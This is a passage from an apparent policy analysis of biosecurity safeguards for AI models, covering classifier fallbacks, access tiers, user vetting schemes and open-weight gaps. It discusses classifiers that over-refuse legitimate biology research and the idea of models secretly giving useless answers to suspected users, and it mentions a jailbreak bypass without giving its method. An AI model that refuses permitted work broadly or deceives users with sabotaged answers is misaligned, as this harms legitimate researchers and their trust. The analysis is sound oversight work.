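*How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, a briefing from the consultancy Forrester, reports that Anthropic also claimed at launch that fallbacks for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry together occurred in under 5% of sessions, and that testing found no universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many requests. If all of those fallbacks had concerned biology, an 85% cut would leave them in fewer than about 0.75% of sessions. The real figure is presumably lower, since some concerned other subjects. But most Fable users aren't biologists,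 so a virologist could still encounter fallbacks often even if the average rate is very low.

The bypass that prompted the export controls came soon after that launch testing. It may not have been universal, but it shows that officials can take little reassurance from a company's failure to find a serious weakness before release. Poireault reported that Anthropic's new classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases. The figure seems to concern cybersecurity, and it measures resistance to one known method, so it doesn't show how well the biology safeguards would work against a new one.

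How much protection a fallback model provides depends on how much weaker it is than the model it replaces. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to work on scientific problems, one of them involving viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the work done with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without it, and the work done with Opus 5.5 would have taken 8.4 days, so the weaker model still helped considerably.

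The gap between the models is even smaller on some tasks. On a test of designing proteins that bind to a target, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports success rates of 85.1% for Mythos 5.2, 79.1% for Mythos 5.1 and 82.6% for Opus 5.5 without its safeguards. If the company used Opus 5.5 as the fallback, a user whose protein-design request was rerouted would get nearly as much help, unless the request triggered Opus's own safeguards. An official should therefore ask for the fallback model's test results and safeguards as well as those of the model named on the report.

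Known cases of misuse also support this. The cases that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including the biological ones, involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The one exception was an attempt to copy the abilities of a Fable or Mythos model. The stronger safeguards may have deterred people, but Fable was also available for only part of the period. Either way, someone who looked only at the newest model would have missed the biological cases.

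Safeguards can also fail because a company doesn't apply them everywhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a group of contractors' conversations ran without the biological filters for eleven months, at an average of about 400,000 a day. The information came from Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026. Contractors are presumably fewer than public users and better known to the company, so the gap was probably less dangerous than it would have been in a public app. Still, an accurate description of the public API would not have revealed it. Officials need a list of every way to access the model, including those for staff and contractors, with the safeguards that apply to each.

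To compare Fable 5.2 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Google's Gemini 4, an official would need at least four figures measured in the same way for each:

- the share of harmful biology requests that the safeguards catch
- the share of ordinary biology requests that they wrongly stop
- how long skilled testers needed to get round them, if they succeeded
- how quickly the company acts on an alert.

Results from tests that each company chose for itself would be less useful, because a weak classifier can look excellent when the harmful requests in the test are easy to detect.

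### Why an app and an API carry different risks

The same model can be safer in one product than in another because the developer sees and controls different things in each. The table shows typical arrangements, though contracts vary.

| | Consumer app | Developer API | API through a cloud reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the developer can identify | The account holder, perhaps only by email address | The business customer, but often not its users | Perhaps only the reseller |
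| What the developer can see | Usually a whole conversation | Whatever the customer's software sends | The same, or less if the reseller keeps the records |
| Volume | Roughly what one person can use | Potentially thousands of requests an hour | Potentially thousands of requests an hour |
| Tools | Mostly those the developer provides | Any the customer connects | Any the customer connects |
| Who can suspend a person | The developer | The customer, unless the developer cuts off the whole business | The customer or the reseller |

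In an app, the vaccine scientist might explain the project and ask a few questions before requesting the comparison, and the developer's safeguards can take all of this into account. Through an API, the scientist's software might send only the protein sequences and a one-line instruction. A person using another company's AI laboratory assistant might not know which model it runs on, and the model's developer might not know about the person.

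However, the API isn't always riskier than the app. An established drug company with a contract, a named administrator and a reputation to protect may be a safer customer than an anonymous person with a free account. In terms of the earlier formula, a public app probably has more malicious users, while an API can give each one more help. If a developer reports only "available in our app and API", the official can't estimate either quantity.

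Requiring users to identify themselves makes later safeguards more useful, because reviewers can compare a request with the user's work and a suspended person can't return as easily. But identity checks slow people down, raise privacy concerns and exclude some legitimate users, and fraud can defeat them. The Forum still classed user verification as experimental in its 2025 overview. An official would want to know which features require identification, because a company could reasonably let anonymous users ask about cell biology but require a name for protein design.

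Fine-tuning weakens a developer's control more than most other features. The Forum warns that refusal training may be less reliable when customers can fine-tune a model, even through an API. Excluding data from the original training may not be enough either. Chan and colleagues report that researchers restored a modest ability to analyse a human virus in Evo 2 by training it further on the kind of data its developers had excluded. If the developer hosts the model, it can still inspect the customer's training data, test the altered model and keep its classifiers in place. When a company reports that customers can fine-tune its model, the official should ask which of these steps it takes.

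Connecting a model to design software and laboratory equipment shortens the path from an answer to a physical product. Some commercial laboratories already run experiments that customers order online. The Forum suggests that governments could require such laboratories to screen sequences and verify users, but it expects regulation to lag behind the technology. An official should find out whether a model can place an order or start an experiment without a person's approval. If a person must approve each one, the description should make clear whether that person works for the user or the laboratory.

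High volume mostly helps people who can sort through the results. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers redirected a drug-discovery model to propose toxic molecules, and it listed tens of thousands of candidates within hours, too many for anyone to make and test by hand. A volume limit would therefore do little to stop a novice, who couldn't tell which candidates were any good, but it might slow a skilled team that could rank them.

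Data retention determines how far back reviewers can look. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring, and at launch it applied the same period to all Fable 5 traffic, as Forrester noted. Thirty days should be enough to investigate a sudden burst of suspicious requests, but it may be too short for a biological project, since even the simplified virus-making tasks in the Active Site trial lasted eight weeks. Unless Anthropic keeps flagged conversations longer, reviewers looking back on the last day of an eight-week project would be missing almost half the record.

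Some businesses want no data retention because their prompts contain trade secrets or patient data. Forrester warned its clients that, once a company stores data for safety monitoring, the government might also gain access to it. Anthropic's solution is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that automatically monitors prompts and answers while they stay in the customer's own storage. Until it is available, some vetted cybersecurity customers can use Mythos 5.2 with no retention. Since the model is equally capable in biology, an official should ask whether the biology classifiers remain on for those customers. Under the new system, it would also matter whether Anthropic's staff can read a conversation that triggers an alert, and whether the customer could delete it first.

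Cloud resellers may handle accounts, logs and suspensions for models they didn't train, and the developer may not know how many people they serve. This isn't necessarily riskier, because a large cloud company may know its business customers better than a young AI company does, but each may assume the other is watching for misuse. An official could check this by asking both companies who performs each step, from issuing the API key to suspending the account.

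### What screening costs legitimate biologists

Biologists have complained about these safeguards, and Anthropic has conceded part of the complaint. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that Anthropic promoted Fable 5 as a tool for drug discovery. Researchers objected when they learned that it would send some biology and chemistry questions to an older model. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* called the range of biology questions that triggered this "sometimes comically" broad.

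Two months later, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". The August update mostly helped students, healthcare professionals and people with everyday health questions. The classifier still blocked requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. These subjects are of greatest concern, but people who develop vaccines, antitoxins and new medicines also need to ask about them.

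Anthropic gives two examples of why it can't easily separate legitimate requests from harmful ones. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier that blocked every request about growing pathogens or isolating toxins would have blocked both kinds of work.

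Anthropic defends the false alarms as a deliberate choice. Its tests suggested that Fable could give a malicious user significant help that they couldn't find elsewhere, which it considered a potentially catastrophic risk. The alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months while the company improved the classifier. Anthropic now directs biologists to its verification programme, which gives vetted users less restrictive safeguards.

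This defence is fairly strong for a model's first few weeks, especially since a user whose question triggers the classifier still gets an answer from a capable model. It weakens the longer the restrictions last. The delay also affects users unequally, because a large drug company can probably get through verification more easily than a small laboratory can.

The published evidence doesn't establish how much research the safeguards have prevented. On a benchmark of scientific research by AI agents, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, and attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. That is a very small loss for science as a whole. But Anthropic gives a protein design score only for Mythos, so a molecular biologist can learn very little from the benchmark average. A better measure would be the share of working virologists' requests that the classifier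 stops, along with how long they wait for an exemption.

Other safeguards could harm honest users without their knowing. The Forum mentions two experimental ideas: training a model on false information about dangerous procedures, and secretly giving slow or useless answers to someone who seems malicious. Either could mislead a legitimate researcher, who might waste months or have an accident. Because many flagged users are likely to be innocent, this risk seems worth taking only in the clearest cases. If a developer did use such methods, officials would have particular reason to know, since users can't report errors they don't know about.

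### Why biological tools are harder to screen

Requests to a biological AI tool often give no clue to their purpose, so a vaccine scientist and an attacker could send exactly the same input, with no explanation for a reviewer to check. Chatbot requests usually contain some clue, even if the user is lying.

The tool's designs are also hard to judge, for the reasons that led Feldman and colleagues to distrust filters. A screen cannot just block every sequence that looks unfamiliar either, because, as Chan and colleagues stress, new sequences are not necessarily dangerous.

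This helps explain why hosts use so few of the safeguards found in chatbots. According to the Frontier Model Forum, by mid-2025 developers had only theorised about training biological tools to refuse requests or monitoring how people use them. That slightly overstates the case, because the API for the larger ESM3 models has safety filters. Developers more often filter the training data or control who gets access.

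The host of a biological tool can use an API to limit the number of designs, keep records, compare an account's requests over time and ask users to state a purpose. The host could also hold back a doubtful design while somebody checks it. Chatbot users need answers in seconds, but a scientist who will spend weeks making and testing a protein could usually wait a day. The main obstacle is staff, since a university laboratory that hosts its own tool is unlikely to have a biosecurity reviewer available.

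AI agents could make screening easier or harder, depending on what information they pass on. When a scientist asks a chatbot to run a protein-design tool, the chatbot's developer sees the scientist's explanation in ordinary language, but the tool's host may see only a sequence from an automated account. In that case, the host would not know who wanted the design or why, and the chatbot's developer might not understand the design. The host could review the request properly if the chatbot also passed on the scientist's stated purpose and a stable account number.

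## How developers check that users are specialists

A stated purpose and a stable account number help a reviewer only if somebody has checked who the user is. A developer may report that its model is for virologists, but an API key also works for a non-specialist or a bot. The most detailed public proposal for checking users is the framework that Carter and Butchello wrote for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) in January 2026. They drew on six interviews about existing access schemes, interviews with 15 people about the framework, and a workshop.

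### Four risk levels and two forms of access

Carter and Butchello place each biological AI tool at one of four risk levels, depending on how far someone could misuse its capabilities. They then set separate conditions for people who receive the full model (the code, training data and weights) and people who use it through an API.

| Risk level | NTI's example | Who may have the full model | Who may use the API |
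|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | A general model trained on many kinds of protein or genome sequences, without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | A model that redesigns a common gene-therapy virus to evade existing immunity, and is unlikely to work for other viruses | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to access the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
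| 4, high | A model trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data on how variants behave | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to access the tool |

Above level 1, API users have to meet only the conditions that apply to the full model one level down, because the host of an API can monitor use and keep its filters in place. For example, a level 3 tool behind an API has the same entry conditions as a level 2 download.

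The discount depends on "appropriate oversight", so a company that kept no logs shouldn't get it. Carter and Butchello don't show that oversight is worth exactly one level, and it may be worth less for some tools, since hosts have few reliable ways to judge a protein design. The discount also leaves level 2 tools with no entry checks on their APIs, although a few interviewees thought basic checks could help keep out bots and language models.

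Ideally, biosecurity experts would help assign a tool's level. Many developers don't have access to them, so Carter and Butchello list ways people could misuse eight types of tool, along with three factors that should raise a tool's level. The factors are new experimental data in the tool's training or validation (especially data on pathogens), the ability to produce working designs very unlike anything in nature, and usefulness across many organisms.

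The paper doesn't give a formula for combining the factors, so two careful developers could reach different answers. It treats generality as a reason for concern, but its highly general level 2 example stays at level 2 because nobody has validated it in a laboratory. An official should therefore ask for the developer's reasoning as well as the level.

A developer can also release only part of a model. The code alone may be enough for a journal's reviewers to judge a new method. Releasing the code with the training data still limits access if most people lack the computing power to train the model, but a well-equipped group could build an equivalent. Releasing the weights gives the fullest access to the model's capabilities. A deployment plan that describes a model only as "partly open" omits the most important detail, which is what parts are released.

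The licence should also become stricter as the risk increases. At level 1, Carter and Butchello suggest that an ordinary open-source licence may be appropriate. At level 2, recipients should share the model only with people who would pass the same checks, and at levels 3 and 4 they shouldn't share it. A licence can't stop anyone from copying a file, so for the riskiest tools the developer could let approved users work with the weights on a protected system that blocks downloads.

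### What users have to prove

The checks build on one another, so users who need a specific project must also pass the lighter checks.

- For identifiable, legitimate users, the host checks an email address or phone number automatically and looks for a link to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in biological AI. Evidence could include an institutional email address, membership of a relevant group, or a reasonable explanation. If the host doesn't know the institution, it looks for a website or other public information.
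- For users with a reason to access the tool, the host also confirms their identity by phone, video call or government-issued identification. It then looks for a connection to science, such as publications, conference talks, an ORCID (a researcher's identification number) or an employer with a relevant mission. Users may also have to complete training on misuse, if a course exists.
- For users with a specific project, the host also verifies the project plans. It can ask for grant documents or evidence of institutional support or oversight, or contact a colleague who knows about the work.

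These checks mostly establish who people are, where they work and what they plan to do, but none of them tests skill. A university accountant with an institutional email address might well pass the lightest check. Anyone can register for an ORCID, so having one is little evidence of expertise unless it has publications linked to it. If a developer reports "vetted biologists" as its users, an official should ask which of these checks they passed.

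Carter and Butchello adapted these checks from the ones DNA synthesis companies use. When a customer orders DNA that resembles part of a pathogen or toxin, those companies often ask for proof that the customer's institution is legitimate and for signed approval from its biosafety officer. This is more than NTI recommends, even at level 4. Lighter checks are reasonable for software that only produces information, but Carter and Butchello accept that tools connected to laboratory robots may need further oversight.

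### The protein-design model at levels 2 and 4

If the hypothetical company's protein-design model is at level 2, the framework permits an API open to anyone with an account, but not a public download. The company can still offer the weights if it checks each recipient's email address and affiliation.

If the company then trains the model on high-risk pathogens and validates it with new laboratory data, the model moves to level 4 and the open API is no longer acceptable. Every API user must prove their identity, their connection to science and their reason for wanting the tool. Anyone who wants the weights must also have a project that requires them.

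A biochemist who has left a university in Kampala to start a two-person enzyme company could use the API without any checks at level 2, and would probably get the weights after pointing to her company's website. At level 4, her old publications and a video call might get her API access. Downloading the weights would be harder because she may have no grant or biosafety committee, and only her co-founder could confirm her plans. A dishonest scientist at a large university might find it easier to produce convincing paperwork.

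Several of NTI's interviewees wanted flexible criteria that account for newer and poorer institutions. One thought a person, rather than an automated system, should judge the evidence. Another project participant stressed free or cheap access for all legitimate users.

These suggestions are sensible, but Carter and Butchello report no test of whether they work. A human reviewer might recognise a good explanation from an unfamiliar company, or might just trust famous universities more. Flexibility can also help an attacker, because "a reasonable explanation" is probably the easiest evidence to invent.

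The earlier arithmetic helps show when the unfairness might be worth accepting. The specialist tool had 5,000 users, of whom an expected 0.05 were malicious, and it was expected to add 0.0025 attacks over, say, a year. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that checks keep out 80% of malicious users and wrongly refuse 5% of honest ones. The expected number of added attacks then falls to 0.0005, and about 250 honest scientists lose access.

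The checks are hard to justify if an attack would kill ten people, because they save only 0.02 lives a year on average, but they save 2,000 a year if an attack could kill a million. This supports NTI's decision to reserve strict checks for the riskiest tools. These estimates depend heavily on the 80%, and nobody has measured the real figure.

### Institutions that vouch for their researchers

A host could ask employers to judge their own scientists instead of judging thousands of them itself. Feldman and colleagues proposed this in their three-tier know-your-customer scheme of February 2026.

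In the first tier, which controls entry, a researcher applies through their university, company or government laboratory, which checks who they are, what their role is and whether the planned use is legitimate. The host decides which institutions to trust, and might consider whether they have a biosafety committee, do federally funded research under established oversight, and have complied with rules in the past. The host would demand more for riskier tools, so few institutions might qualify for a model that can design whole genomes.

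In the second tier, software compares each design with known pathogens and hazardous functions. If a design looks worrying and doesn't fit the user's stated purpose, the host can freeze it while a person investigates. The third tier covers behaviour over time, such as repeated flagged designs or work that drifts from the declared project. Only a person can decide to suspend an account.

Besides identity checks and monitoring, the scheme borrows two practices from banks' efforts against money laundering. Banks look harder at higher-risk customers, and they can share information about suspicious ones. Feldman and colleagues would have hosts share a list of people and institutions that have lost access, because a suspended user could otherwise move to another tool.

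Institutions would have a strong reason to vet people carefully, because a host could cut off every researcher at an institution that repeatedly vouched for the wrong people. But that threat might make universities too cautious. Feldman and colleagues would let institutions sponsor independent researchers, which would help the biochemist in Kampala if her old university agreed. But the university would gain little by agreeing and could lose its own access if she misused the tool.

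The shared list also makes mistakes more serious, because a scientist whom one host wrongly suspended could lose access to most of the important tools at once. Feldman and colleagues leave appeals and review times to each host, although a shared list would seem to need a shared appeals process. Hosts acting voluntarily might also lack legal arrangements for exchanging information, which banks have.

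Biology has some precedent for relying on institutions. Under the US Federal Select Agent Program, the government decides which dangerous pathogens and toxins to regulate and who is legally barred from handling them. Laboratories register, appoint a responsible official and control day-to-day access. The Justice Department also assesses the individuals who want access. The basic version of Feldman and colleagues' scheme includes no such assessment, so the precedent better supports their proposal that the government directly vet users of the riskiest models.

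Malicious insiders are the hardest problem for any scheme of this kind. Feldman and colleagues admit that someone with a genuine position could do legitimate work while slowly testing the system's limits, and that a state could set up a front institution. They think the scheme would mainly deter people acting alone and make misuse easier to trace. Banks have learned to investigate customers who hide behind complicated ownership. Similar methods might expose front institutions, but Feldman and colleagues offer no evidence that they would work for laboratories.

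Checking credentials alone would not have excluded the lead scientist of Aum Shinrikyo, who had a doctorate in virology, but checking his employer and project might have. In the cases that Anthropic disrupted in 2026, users' behaviour seems to have revealed more than their qualifications. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which relays a New York Times report, describes researchers who got round geographic restrictions and took steps to hide the purpose of their work. Anthropic doesn't know whether they meant to make a weapon. Their expertise would have helped them in an application, so Anthropic needed to keep monitoring users after they had passed its checks.

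### How OpenAI vets users of GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI runs the best documented programme of this kind. In April 2026 it announced GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model, and offered it to qualified business customers in the United States (*Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). Early partners included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, the Allen Institute and the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific. In September OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide.

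Biologists can now apply to OpenAI in several ways. OpenAI's help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of the specialist model and a plan for academic laboratories. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers OpenAI's general models, and the *Rosalind Biodefense Program* invites proposals for defensive projects.

| Route | Who can apply | What they get |
|---|---|---|
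| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations whose research purpose fits their mission | OpenAI's general models for legitimate biology |
| GPT-Rosalind Discovery | Organisations with a business agreement | An older Rosalind model for everyday research |
| GPT-Rosalind Research | The same organisations, after further review | Rosalind models for frontier biology, including the newest |
| Rosalind Academic Plan | Laboratories at US universities | Sponsored access through OpenAI's apps, but not the API |
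| Rosalind Biodefense | Qualified teams worldwide with defensive projects | Free use of GPT-Rosalind through the API |

OpenAI's *Request access* set three conditions for the original preview. An organisation had to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit. It needed a way to report misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person accountable for safety. It also had to give access only to people with an approved need, and remove that access promptly when the need ended.

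Applicants for OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense initiative submit a project plan and answer questions about biosecurity and access controls. This process resembles NTI's highest level of checking, since it covers a particular project as well as an institution. When the initiative launched in May 2026, its partners included Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development. The Johns Hopkins laboratory planned to use the model to screen altered enzymes for medicines and other countermeasures.

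OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) does not allow even approved users to do dangerous gain-of-function research, which broadly means work that could make a pathogen more harmful. The company can also narrow or withdraw access as circumstances change.

OpenAI appears to check organisations much more closely than individual scientists. During the preview, the person who submitted the application had to pass a government identification check. Under the current rules, a verified owner or administrator must give final approval, and administrators can then add approved users by email address. The organisation is therefore largely responsible for deciding whether each user is a specialist, much as Feldman and colleagues propose. If OpenAI tells an official that all its users were vetted, the official should ask whether the company vetted each person or only their employer.

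Discovery users get a less capable model and stricter monitoring than Research users. This makes sense if the extra review before Research access reliably identifies trustworthy organisations. It is riskier if the threat is a malicious insider at an approved organisation, who would have the more capable model and less monitoring.

Stolen and shared accounts are a problem for every programme that vets people at the start. OpenAI bars customers from sharing credentials or offering its specialist model to outsiders through their own products. Under its separate programme for general models, customers agree to tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect unauthorised access or misuse. They also attest that they have a named person who oversees the programme and baseline controls against insider threats, such as regular access reviews.

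The 24-hour rule helps only once somebody notices the problem. If a doctoral student lent a colleague a login, the employer might never find out, and OpenAI wouldn't either unless the colleague's requests looked unusual. Carter and Butchello suggest further verification for people who make very many requests. That could catch someone who uses a stolen login to generate thousands of designs, but not someone who uses it to ask a few careful questions.

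Small laboratories may struggle with these conditions. A group of four people can't easily separate duties or appoint someone to watch for insider threats. Most customers in the general-model programme must also agree to cover OpenAI's costs if a breach of the terms leads to a third-party claim. A large drug company can absorb that risk more easily than a start-up.

OpenAI reduced some of the barriers in October 2026 by introducing the academic plan, which offers sponsored access to eligible laboratories (*Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*). But a laboratory at a university in Kenya can't use that plan and would have to apply through a business agreement or propose a defensive project to Rosalind Biodefense. The biggest subsidy for ordinary academic research therefore goes to a country where universities are already comparatively rich. An official could judge the programme's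 fairness much better if OpenAI reported how many applications it refused, from which countries, and why.

The EU's Code of Practice lists limiting API access to vetted users as an example of a safeguard. A developer that follows the Code could claim this safeguard whether it checks only email addresses or reviews every project. The developer's Model Report would be far more useful if it described the checks.

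### What other developers do

Anthropic has taken longer to admit biologists to its strongest models. According to *Expanding support for scientists*, it is working with the US government on a programme to give life sciences professionals access to Mythos-class models, and has enrolled the first participants. Under a separate plan for academic and non-profit laboratories, Anthropic verifies the head of each laboratory, who can then add other researchers. Biologists on that plan are limited to the weaker Opus models for now.

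In June 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an export control order requiring Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reports that Anthropic shut out everyone because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time. Nationality is a poor guide to whether someone is a biologist or a danger, but the episode shows that a company can't quickly enforce a rule about users that depends on something it has never checked. Officials who may one day want to restrict a model to certain users need to know in advance which facts the developer has verified.

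Some biological tools already come in two forms, as NTI recommends. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold3 through its server, but requires people to show a non-commercial affiliation before they can download the weights. The ESM3 model that people can download is weaker than the ones available through the API.

Neither arrangement matches the NTI framework exactly. AlphaFold3 predicts how proteins interact with other molecules, much like NTI's example of a level 1 tool, which anyone could download. Google DeepMind's condition is stricter, but it excludes companies rather than dangerous people. Carter and Butchello note that commercial developers often consider security and misuse in these decisions, but many also want to protect valuable property, so an official can't assume that every access restriction in a deployment plan is there for biosecurity.

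ESM3's smaller model is close to NTI's level 2 example, for which Carter and Butchello would want at least an affiliation check before download. EvolutionaryScale could argue for level 1 because it left certain viral sequences out of the training data. The framework doesn't specify how much weight to give such exclusions.

Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) used tiered access to restrict the data and software from their study, published in *Science* in 2025. The study tested whether DNA companies' screening could recognise dangerous sequences that AI tools had disguised. Other researchers need the results to improve screening, but some of the data and software could also help people evade it.

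Carter and Butchello describe an unnamed organisation with very similar materials. It planned to verify each applicant's identity, their link to the life sciences and their reason for asking. Applicants would then sign an agreement whose terms depended on which materials they wanted. Strict checks suit this case because the people who need the materials are a fairly small professional group. The same process would be much harder to run for a protein-design tool with thousands of users.

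### Who pays for the checks, and who has to give their name

The unnamed organisation expected to spend staff time on every applicant and money on lawyers. Other small organisations in NTI's case studies mentioned the cost of cloud computing, but staff at US national laboratories were confident that they had the computers, lawyers and procedures to manage access. This is reassuring about national laboratories, but Rivera's objection was that most university groups couldn't afford the work.

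Many interviewees thought that the lightest checks would add little burden for users, because biologists already register for other services. That is plausible, but the developer also has to keep the registration system running, which Carter and Butchello recognise could be difficult for groups with few resources or high staff turnover. For example, a doctoral student might build the system and then graduate, leaving nobody to answer applications.

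The main proposed solution is a shared platform that hosts many tools and checks users on the developers' behalf. Funders would pay for the computing or build new platforms where necessary. CEPI has committed to a platform for its own biological AI tools. The model-sharing site Hugging Face can require registration and a licence agreement, which might be enough for some low-risk tools.

Shared platforms should be cheaper than having every laboratory build its own, though interviewees warned that they would still be expensive to set up and maintain. Carter and Butchello don't estimate the cost per tool or per user, so it is unclear from their work how many academic developers the funders could support. Journals would also have to be persuaded to cooperate, because many require authors to make their models openly available. One group in the case studies had few places to publish results from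 a restricted model.

Whoever runs the platform will hold a list of scientists and what they work on. Some interviewees said international users might not trust a platform run by the US government, which complicates Rivera's suggestion that national laboratories could host riskier tools. One interviewee added that some scientists might hesitate to identify themselves because their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

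Carter and Butchello don't report a direct reply to that fear, and one interviewee's comment can't show how common it is. An independent platform might reassure people who distrust a particular government, but it could still suffer a data breach or receive a legal demand for its records. A university could instead vouch for its researchers under code numbers, keep the names itself and release one only when a reviewer finds serious signs of misuse. Investigations would take longer, and a dishonest university could protect its own staff. The shared exclusion list that Feldman and colleagues want would also be harder to maintain, since a suspended scientist could return under a new number from a different employer.

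## Whether freely downloadable models make deployment reports pointless

User checks work only while people need somebody's permission to use a model. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can't identify the users, see what they do or block their access. In discussing cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues point out that a capable open-weight model lets attackers work entirely offline, without any oversight. The same would be true of someone planning a biological attack.

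This is the basis of a serious objection to item four. Suppose one company vets everyone who uses its API and reports this accurately, while a rival publishes the weights of a model that is almost as good. Anyone the first company turns away can download the second model. The official has a detailed report about the people who passed the checks but knows nothing about those who failed. Developers with the most controls also have the most to report, so the reports would mainly describe the safest part of the market.

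The invented numbers from earlier show how much this could matter. The public model had ten malicious users and raised each one's chance of success by 0.001. Suppose its developer adds perfect safeguards, but an open-weight model offers four-fifths as much help.

| Situation | Malicious users who get help | Rise in each one's chance of success | Added expected attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| API without safeguards | 10 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
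| Perfect safeguards, no open-weight model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect safeguards, all ten switch to the open-weight model | 10 | 0.0008 | 0.008 |
| Perfect safeguards, three manage to switch | 3 | 0.0008 | 0.0024 |

Perfect safeguards prevent only a fifth of the added attacks if all ten switch to an open model, but about three-quarters if only three can. The objection is therefore stronger when the open models are better and more people can use them.

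### How open biological AI is

Bengio and colleagues cite two studies that make the field look very open. In one, 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools had high misuse potential, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. In the other, only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguard.

The first study is the Global Risk Index, by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank. As Zakaria (2026) explains in *Global Risk Index*, the researchers defined eight categories of tool, such as protein engineering and predicting the properties of pathogens. They found 1,131 tools (Chan and colleagues give the total as 1,107) and chose 57 for detailed assessment. They scored each of the 57 on its misuse-relevant capabilities and on its maturity and availability, then combined the scores.

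RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they need case-by-case follow-up. The 61.5% therefore refers to only eight of the 13 Red tools. Availability also counts towards the score, so open tools were more likely to be rated Red.

Another result from the index is probably more informative. According to Chan and colleagues, there was no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its accessibility, so developers did not seem to be restricting access to the more dangerous tools especially.

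The 3% figure probably comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025), Villalobos and Atanasov reported that fewer than 3% of more than 360 biological models had safeguards such as data filtering or access controls. The most capable models tended to have more safeguards.

A newer and much larger count had almost the same result. For Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (2026), researchers searched academic databases and used language models to screen about 34,000 papers and extract details. Of the 1,196 models they identified that had been released since September 2024, 3.2% had a documented safeguard. Nearly all the frontier language models had one, but only 1.4% of the other models (about 17) did. The researchers checked by hand every safeguard the screening found, but they didn't check most of the models for which it found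 none, so the true share could be somewhat higher.

Only about 23% of the models in Epoch AI's new count had open weights, which is surprising because Bengio and colleagues say that most biological AI tools are open-weight. Part of the difference may be that Epoch AI took its information from papers, which don't always mention weights posted elsewhere. But a model without public weights isn't necessarily under anyone's control. About 46% of developers shared their training data and 28% their training code, and most of the models are small, so a competent group could sometimes train its own version. Only 3.8% of the models were available solely through an API, the arrangement that gives a developer an API design to report.

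Open models also spread when other people build on them. Epoch AI found that 253 of the models were fine-tuned versions of existing ones, including 58 built on ESM-2, a family of protein models. A report released with ESM-2 could not have listed the users of those 58 models, because the models didn't exist yet.

### How far open-weight language models lag behind closed ones

The best open-weight general-purpose models are some months behind the best closed ones. The newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* relays an Epoch AI estimate that the gap has been about four months since January 2026, but notes that this uses a generous definition of catching up. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated a gap of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. In July, CAISI judged in its *Assessment of Z.ai's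 GLM-5.2* (2026) that this Chinese model, released in June, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Its overall abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier.

The gap between open and closed models is harder to establish in biology. It was very small in August 2025, when OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that this model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk. Leading models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well.

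Closed models have improved a lot since then. In April 2026, SecureBio found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert who had taken the Virology Capabilities Test. CAISI did not publish a separate biology score for GLM-5.2. The closest result is its score of 74.5% on olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology. GPT-5.5 scored 79% on the same problems, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 83%. These scores suggest a moderate gap, but olympiad problems are a poor substitute for questions about laboratory work with viruses.

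An attacker may get more use from a model that answers sensitive biology questions than from one that scores a few points higher on tests but refuses. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered such questions more often and in more detail than the US models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models. The test did not measure whether the answers were correct. CAISI also warned that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust those are.

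If these estimates are about right, safeguards on a closed model keep most attackers from using its newest abilities for roughly four to eight months. A report on a closed model would be more useful if it named the best open-weight alternative and compared the two on the same biology tests. Otherwise an official can't tell how much additional capability the safeguards are keeping from attackers.

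### Who can use a downloaded model

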